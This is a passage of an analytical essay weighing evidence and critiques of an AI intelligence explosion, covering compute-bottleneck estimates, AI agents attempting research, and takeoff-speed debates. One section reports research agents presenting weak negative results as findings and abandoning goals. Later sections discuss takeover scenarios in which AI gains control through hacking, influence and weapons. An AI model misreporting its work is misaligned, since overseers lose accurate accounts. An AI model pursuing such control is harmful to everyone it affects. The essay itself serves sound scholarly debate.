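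Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out that if σ is above 1, an explosion can happen on fixed hardware, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would cause an explosion. They considered that condition "fairly implausible".

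Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies had responded to prices. Researchers' pay rose while computing got cheaper, and a company that can easily use chips in place of people should respond by buying many more chips per researcher. They put together 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that AI did none of the research in those years.

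They got opposite answers depending on how they counted computing power. When they counted it directly, σ was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace it. They then counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its latest model. Each of these experiments had become more expensive, because models had grown faster than computing had become cheaper. With this measure, σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

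| Data | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

With the different price calculation in the middle column, σ falls below 1, which reverses the conclusion. Whitfill and Wu therefore overstate the agreement when they describe the robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so σ could easily be below 1 in that period too.

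The data are weak as well. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training models in every year. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues including Whitfill and Wu, cites a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, the result for large experiments could be, in Whitfill and Wu's words, "badly wrong".

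The study does establish that much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Yudkowsky's guess that faster thinking would speed up AI research 50-fold also depended on this. Eth and Davidson point out, in favour of small experiments, that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some discoveries are of little use until a company can train at the larger scale. Lambert's experience of post-training, where a change can improve one ability and harm another, also counts against relying on small tests.

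Training time is another possible bottleneck, because companies may take months to train each new model. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion without preventing it. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the training run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to build a more capable system. Each run could then be shorter than the last, although a company racing its competitors might prefer to use the whole gain for capability.

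### What AI agents can do in AI research

Walsh pointed out that Deep Speech 2 learned to transcribe speech without getting any better at learning, but AI systems now improve learning methods. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. In one project, agents searched for better ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. In another, agents working in parallel found better ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. In a third, a system called AIDE2 improves the tools and instructions of an automated research loop, which comes close to what Walsh thought was missing.

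So Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving at it no longer describes what machines can do. Most of these gains are modest, however, and people choose the score that the agents try to raise. According to Whitfill and Wu, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut the time to train a language model by 1 per cent. Halving the training time would take 69 gains of that size, and Eth and Davidson estimate that ordinary software progress halves it about every six months.

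Agents have done much worse at research without a score. Kirgis and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, tested this with two unpublished submissions to the NeurIPS conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments and full web access. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

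They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But they then ruled out their own hypotheses using small or artificial data sets and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

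The agents also had AI reviewers check their drafts. Over dozens of revisions, the reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This supports Lambert's claim that research judgement lags behind coding, and suggests that the agents' main difficulty was acting on criticism.

The test covered only two papers, too few to show how often agents fail. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, though companies have released stronger models since. The usual alternative, submitting AI-written papers to blind review, is unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half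 of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones accepted.

The importance of these weaknesses for an explosion depends on how quickly they disappear. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), a theoretical paper, separates two effects of better technology: AI does more research with the same computing power, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Each 1 per cent improvement in technology reduces that share by μ per cent. If people must do 10 per cent of the tasks today, a hundredfold improvement would reduce their share to 1 per cent if μ is 0.5, but would leave it above 6 per cent if μ is 0.1.

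This turns Lambert's disagreement with Greenblatt about the remaining human work into a number that someone could try to measure. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so a high μ wouldn't be enough for an explosion if nothing could replace large experiments. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer AI models on more papers, which could show whether the human share is shrinking.

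### How much of its own research Anthropic has automated

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside a company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figures use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything from identifying the problem to deploying the solution. "Leads" is AL4, meaning Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction.

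Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledged the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Small rating errors could not explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. But the models doing the rating might share the blind spots of the models they rate, and Anthropic sells the product it is measuring.

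The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, if agents do many low-value tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and the index can't measure how much their work was worth.

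Anthropic has run into one of Lambert's bottlenecks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint, which Anthropic called a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic still thinks progress is unlikely to stall, because it sees no sign of the curves flattening. Both can be true, because a bottleneck limits the speed-up without stopping progress.

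Anthropic also looked for an effect on the overall pace of progress. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, it found no sustained doubling of that pace due to AI. A smaller speed-up is still possible, but the finding shows that a company can hand over a large share of its research to AI without a dramatic acceleration.

### How strong the whole loop is

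Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Their reasoning amounts to three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort leads to about one doubling of efficiency.
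2. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
3. For progress to accelerate by itself, those 4.5 points have to more than double research effort in turn. Each point must therefore make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

They had no direct measurement of the gain per point, so they used Anthropic staff's reports about their own work. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster, and one well-known trial found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have required about a ninefold gain overall.

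Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. They called the calculation very rough, and two of its inputs could change the result. They thought the fourfold figure was probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported 1.4-fold to twofold gains, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Faster coding also speeds up research less than proportionally, because research needs other things besides labour.

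The other input, the threefold yearly gain in efficiency, could be too low because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages combined. If that is right and research effort only tripled, each doubling of effort produced roughly two doublings of efficiency, and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point. Anthropic's fourfold gain would then be enough for acceleration, but the twofold gain in METR's survey would not.

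The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones. Anthropic compared its models' decisions at particular moments in research projects with those of its human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI would be unlikely to increase the share so much if it saw no benefit, but the figure doesn't measure the benefit, and the share may have been tiny at the start.

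Even if the gain passes the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts also have little room for improvement, such as the efficiency of GPU programs, whereas other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

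## Which of the safety writers' arguments the critics answered

Of the five claims behind an intelligence explosion, the estimates by Cunningham and colleagues test only the claim that the returns to better AI are high enough for progress to accelerate. Nearly all the critics argued against that claim, but they disagreed with each other about the other four.

The table covers six critiques by AI researchers and, for comparison, a 2024 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. "Granted" includes claims that a critic accepted only for the sake of argument.

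| Critic | The loop exists | Progress accelerates | The ceiling is far above humans | The change is fast | Intelligence brings power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis (2014) | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Argued against | Argued against |
| Walsh (2016) | Argued against | Argued against | Argued against | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Chollet (2012, 2017) | Granted | Argued against | Argued against | Argued against | Argued against |
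| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | Granted | Granted, later argued against | Granted | Argued against | Argued against |
| Dettmers (2025) | Granted | Argued against | Argued against | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Lambert (2025, 2026) | Granted | Argued against | Not addressed | Argued against | Not addressed |
| Thorstad (2024) | Granted | Argued against | Not addressed | Argued against | Argued against |

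Only Walsh argued against the self-improvement loop itself, by distinguishing between doing a task and improving at it. AI systems have since helped to improve learning algorithms, which counts against that argument. It doesn't count against his argument about diminishing returns, where he allowed that a machine might improve itself "an infinite number of times".

Chollet's first cell is uncertain because he can be read as either rejecting or accepting the first claim. He asked whether future superhuman AIs could develop AI greater than themselves, and answered, "No, no more than any of us can." But he also expected civilisation to use each generation of AI to build the next, which is all the first claim requires. Dettmers expects agents to write nearly all code, so he accepts some form of the loop, but thinks even a superintelligence would do little to improve chips or software.

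Walsh and Chollet both accepted that machines might surpass people, so their doubts about the limit of intelligence are about how far above us it is. Chollet wrote that our environment "puts a hard limit on how intelligent any individual can be", but this limit would rise if the environment improved. Thorstad argued that physical constraints would slow the growth of intelligence, but didn't say how high it could go.

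Davis's review leaves the most arguments unanswered. He uses Einstein to argue that the step from ordinary to exceptional ability may be hard, which leaves open whether the gains would build on one another after that step. In Walsh's definition of the singularity, machines "quickly" exceed the human level, but he discussed the size of each gain and not how long it would take.

### Whether the critics described the arguments fairly

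Brundage complained in his review of *Superintelligence* that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas "abound". Davis, Walsh and Chollet mostly described the idea of an intelligence explosion accurately but left out much of the reasoning behind it.

Bensinger, replying to Davis for MIRI, objected that Bostrom never called intelligence infinite. But Davis had explained in a footnote that he used the word to mean a quantity limited only by the finite size of the universe and similar considerations. Bostrom had written that his growth curve would fail as a machine approached the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". Davis and Bostrom were therefore closer on this point than Bensinger's objection suggests. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* found no significant misrepresentation in Davis's review.

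The review's larger fault is that it answers so little of Bostrom's case for a fast rise. Thorstad counts five reasons in Bostrom's fourth chapter for expecting recalcitrance to be low:

- Programmers could quickly improve the first emulation of a human brain.
- A machine could absorb far more knowledge, such as the whole Library of Congress.
- Its owners could run it on more or faster hardware.
- One missing insight about software might be enough to produce superintelligence.
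- A machine might become good enough at general reasoning to start improving itself.

Davis took up only the one about hardware.

Walsh cited eleven works in 2016, including Bostrom's book, but the passage he quoted came from a 2002 article by Bostrom. He mentioned the book only as a prediction of a singularity and a warning about it. He didn't discuss recalcitrance or cite Yudkowsky's report on returns.

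Walsh quoted Chalmers accurately but attacked the wrong step of his argument. In the quoted sentence, Chalmers was explaining how people might get from human-level AI to what he called AI+, a system more intelligent than any human. Walsh expected superhuman machines, so he already accepted the conclusion of that step. He disputed the next step, from AI+ to vastly greater intelligence, which relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Walsh nearly answered that thesis when he criticised the assumption that each generation improves on the last by a constant fraction, but he didn't link the assumption to Chalmers or mention that Chalmers had also worried about diminishing returns.

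In 2017 Chollet argued against the scenario in which a "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems designs better AIs and soon leaves human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, said this was "more or less" what he had meant when he coined "seed AI" in 1998. By 2017 he preferred to ask how a system's abilities grow with more resources and further optimisation, whether or not the system improves itself. An argument only about self-improving systems doesn't cover that broader question.

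Chollet also wrote that believers imagine intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can grow regardless of its situation. Yudkowsky rejected this, saying he knew of no major technical writer who had claimed it. But in the same reply he asked why an AI that could design its own biology would still need most of what the human economy produces. Chollet exaggerated the view, but his objection still applies to a scenario in which a machine needs so little from its surroundings.

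The later exchanges were more direct. Lambert responded to *AI 2027* by name, although Greenblatt disputed his description of its assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team, in which each side named evidence that would count against its own view. Dettmers argued against belief in superintelligence in general and didn't examine anyone's model of growth.

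### Thorstad's answer to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad concentrated on growth. He gave five reasons to doubt that machines near the human level would go on to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent:

1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas get harder to find.
3. Bottlenecks slow growth.
4. Resources and physical laws limit it.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

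To support the last, Thorstad noted that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. He also cited research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoirs, where exponentially more computing had brought only linear gains. But these gains depend on the measure used, as did the gains Felten measured with chess ratings, and Thorstad answered only that anyone who prefers a different measure should supply one.

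Thorstad was more successful against Chalmers's comparison of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person. He objected that this is one example from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high over a long series of machines. He also argued that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Chalmers allows "intelligence" to be replaced by another ability, such as design, but then the example works only if Turing's computers were good designers, and it isn't clear that they could design anything.

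Thorstad thought some of Bostrom's five reasons were plausible but too weak. For instance, he argued that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has "only taken us so far". He thought the ideas about a missing insight and general reasoning restated the hope of an explosion without adding evidence. Bensinger had pointed out that Bostrom's equations were "intended for illustration only", but Bostrom himself linked their assumptions to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts. Thorstad's objection that this doubling had taken ever more research was therefore fair.

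Thorstad's argument is weaker when he claims that the singularity hypothesis is false than when he only doubts it. He writes that one bottleneck "is enough to slow growth", but in his summary he claims that one would be enough to "halt" an explosion. He notes that several models by proponents already assume that research gets harder. In such models, progress can still accelerate if the supply of machine researchers grows fast enough. His paper gives good reasons not to be confident in the hypothesis without better evidence, but it doesn't justify his remark that the hypothesis's "falsity" should be uncontroversial.

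He also conceded that progress may still go "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge even if research gets harder. A machine only ten times as capable as the best human researchers would fall short of the singularity as he defines it, but could still be extremely important.

### The harmless supernova

The general reply to critics who find limits to growth is that something finite can still be unmanageable. Yudkowsky's example is a supernova, whose heat is finite but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit. Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* lists six arguments that make this mistake, and five of them resemble something the critics wrote.

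| Argument that a supernova is harmless | Similar point about AI |
|---|---|
| Its energy is bounded | Walsh and Chollet: self-improvement reaches a limit |
| Temperature is continuous | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI research will become automated gradually |
| It lacks divine powers | Davis: Bostrom assumes virtual omnipotence |
| Thermonuclear weapons are a precedent | Chollet: civilisation already improves itself recursively |
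| "Heat" is hard to define | Davis, Narayanan and Kapoor: intelligence has no single scale |

A critic's argument may resemble the fallacy without committing it. Walsh argued that growth would have a limit, but he wanted people to start planning for AI's effects on work and war. Davis thought general AI was potentially dangerous and proposed an off switch that a robot couldn't reach. Both denied that machines would become vastly powerful, but neither concluded that they would be safe. A reader commented under the page that the fallacy might be a straw man without quotations from real people.

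The reply does show that "limited" doesn't imply "safe". In Walsh's own example, where each gain is half the previous one, intelligence can level off far above the human level. Walsh would then be right about the limit, but people would still face machines far more intelligent than themselves.

But the reply doesn't show that the limit is high. A campfire is also finite, and a flame-retardant suit may be enough protection against it. We know a supernova is different because astronomers have measured the energy it releases, but nobody has a comparable measurement for machine intelligence. If the limit were 10 per cent above the best human, Walsh would be right about it, and much of the fear of vastly superior machines would be misplaced.

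Proponents need separate evidence about the ceiling to complete the argument, and Bostrom gave some. Light travels more than a million times faster than signals in the brain, and nerve signals give off more than a million times as much heat as thermodynamics requires. These figures make it likely that a machine could think much faster than a person or use much less energy. They don't show how much better its ideas would be, or whether anyone could manufacture hardware that approaches those limits.

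The supernova reply is less convincing against arguments from precedent. Yudkowsky answered Chollet's examples of self-improving loops that haven't exploded by pointing out that a nuclear weapon is also a feedback loop, but a much faster one. That shows that loops can behave very differently, but it gives no reason to ignore the closest examples when estimating how fast an AI loop would run, especially since AI companies also depend on scientists, factories and customers.

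### Christiano's slow takeoff

Some arguments for taking AI risk seriously don't depend on an explosion of the kind Bostrom described. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that before people build a superintelligent system, they will probably build a slightly worse version, which would already transform the world and bring nearly as much military power. AI could therefore become dangerous without any single project getting far ahead of the others.

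Christiano turned this into a forecast about the world economy. In a slow takeoff, the economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be extremely fast by any historical standard, and he still expected growth to accelerate. His scenario is close to what Yudkowsky called combustion, in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy.

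A later model by Tom Davidson shows how quickly gradual progress could happen. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. Yudkowsky argued that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary technology could have less than a tenth of the effect. Chimpanzees, he said, have most of the biological equipment behind human intelligence but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He expected the world economy to grow by about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone.

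Yudkowsky also argued that bureaucracy would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and institutions caused most of the remaining delay. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same kind of evidence to argue that people will have time to adapt. But if Yudkowsky is right, slow adoption would remove the economic warning signs that Christiano expects. Their evidence about hospitals and factories therefore counts more against Christiano's forecast than against Yudkowsky's.

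Davis's objection to a single scale of intelligence barely affects Christiano's argument, because Christiano can measure economic output. Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving at it also has little force, because Christiano's argument doesn't depend on whether one machine can redesign itself. Walsh's and Chollet's arguments about diminishing returns matter more, because Christiano expects the economy to accelerate. Lambert's near-term forecast is compatible with serious danger, since he also expects "socially destabilizing" changes within a few years. Dettmers would undermine Christiano's argument if he could show that hardware limits will stop progress before AI can transform the economy.

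An argument by Joe Carlsmith, which Thorstad discusses, needs even less growth. Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's superpowers with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad thinks that arguments like this are an improvement, but that without an explosion they have more to prove:

- They must explain how AI systems could take control when people and rival systems have time to respond.
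- They must show that the systems could cause a permanent catastrophe for humanity, when even the deliberate misuse of every nuclear weapon would probably fall short of one.
- If the danger is further away, they must explain why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to a better-informed generation.

It is reasonable to ask how a catastrophe would happen, and growth curves can't show that. The point about timing applies only if slower growth also delays the danger. Either an explosion or a slow takeoff could start next year or in 50 years. Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, which may come later in a slow takeoff.

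A slow takeoff also has its own risks. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall, but isn't clearly safer in every respect. Someone who accepts all the critics' arguments against an intelligence explosion would still have to assess those risks.

### The evidence on returns

Thorstad asked proponents for "many excellent reasons" to expect sustained growth, and Felten thought they had the burden of proof. Good had offered no evidence about returns, and Chalmers had offered only the example of Turing. Yudkowsky offered more evidence, and in 2017 he referred Chollet to the pages in his 2013 report that discuss how valuable larger brains had been to human ancestors.

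Yudkowsky's argument uses population genetics. A larger brain uses more energy, so natural selection favours an increase in size only if the benefit outweighs the extra energy used. The ancestors of modern humans evolved larger and larger brains over a few million years. He inferred that each addition to brain size had become more valuable over that time, presumably because the brain's "software" had improved.

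The growth of our ancestors' brains is evidence that better software can raise the value of more hardware, but this inference depends on how hard larger brains were to support. If our ancestors found richer food, supporting a larger brain would have become easier, and brains could have grown even if the benefit of extra tissue stayed the same. Natural selection also rewards surviving offspring, which is a poor measure of the ability to do research. And engineers may find the next improvement more or less easily than evolution did.

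Chollet and Walsh didn't address this evidence in their main works arguing against an explosion. Thorstad, the philosopher who examined the growth arguments most closely, replies in detail to Chalmers and Bostrom but doesn't answer the 2013 report, which was the most careful early attempt to estimate returns. He cites it mainly as a source for the argument that AI threatens humanity. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Christiano in 2021, saying that Christiano had explained why evolution might be a misleading guide to AI but hadn't proposed another curve to replace it.

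Proponents have since produced evidence about AI research itself. Forethought's estimates of r, which measures the returns to research effort, come much closer to what the critics asked for than a comparison with Turing or *Homo erectus*. But their range is consistent with both slowing progress and an explosion, so they don't meet Thorstad's standard. They would also have to hold while AI improved by several orders of magnitude, but the data cover a much smaller improvement.

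None of the six critiques by AI researchers includes an estimate of r, though Kapoor and Narayanan's later work on AI agents gives some evidence about one bottleneck.
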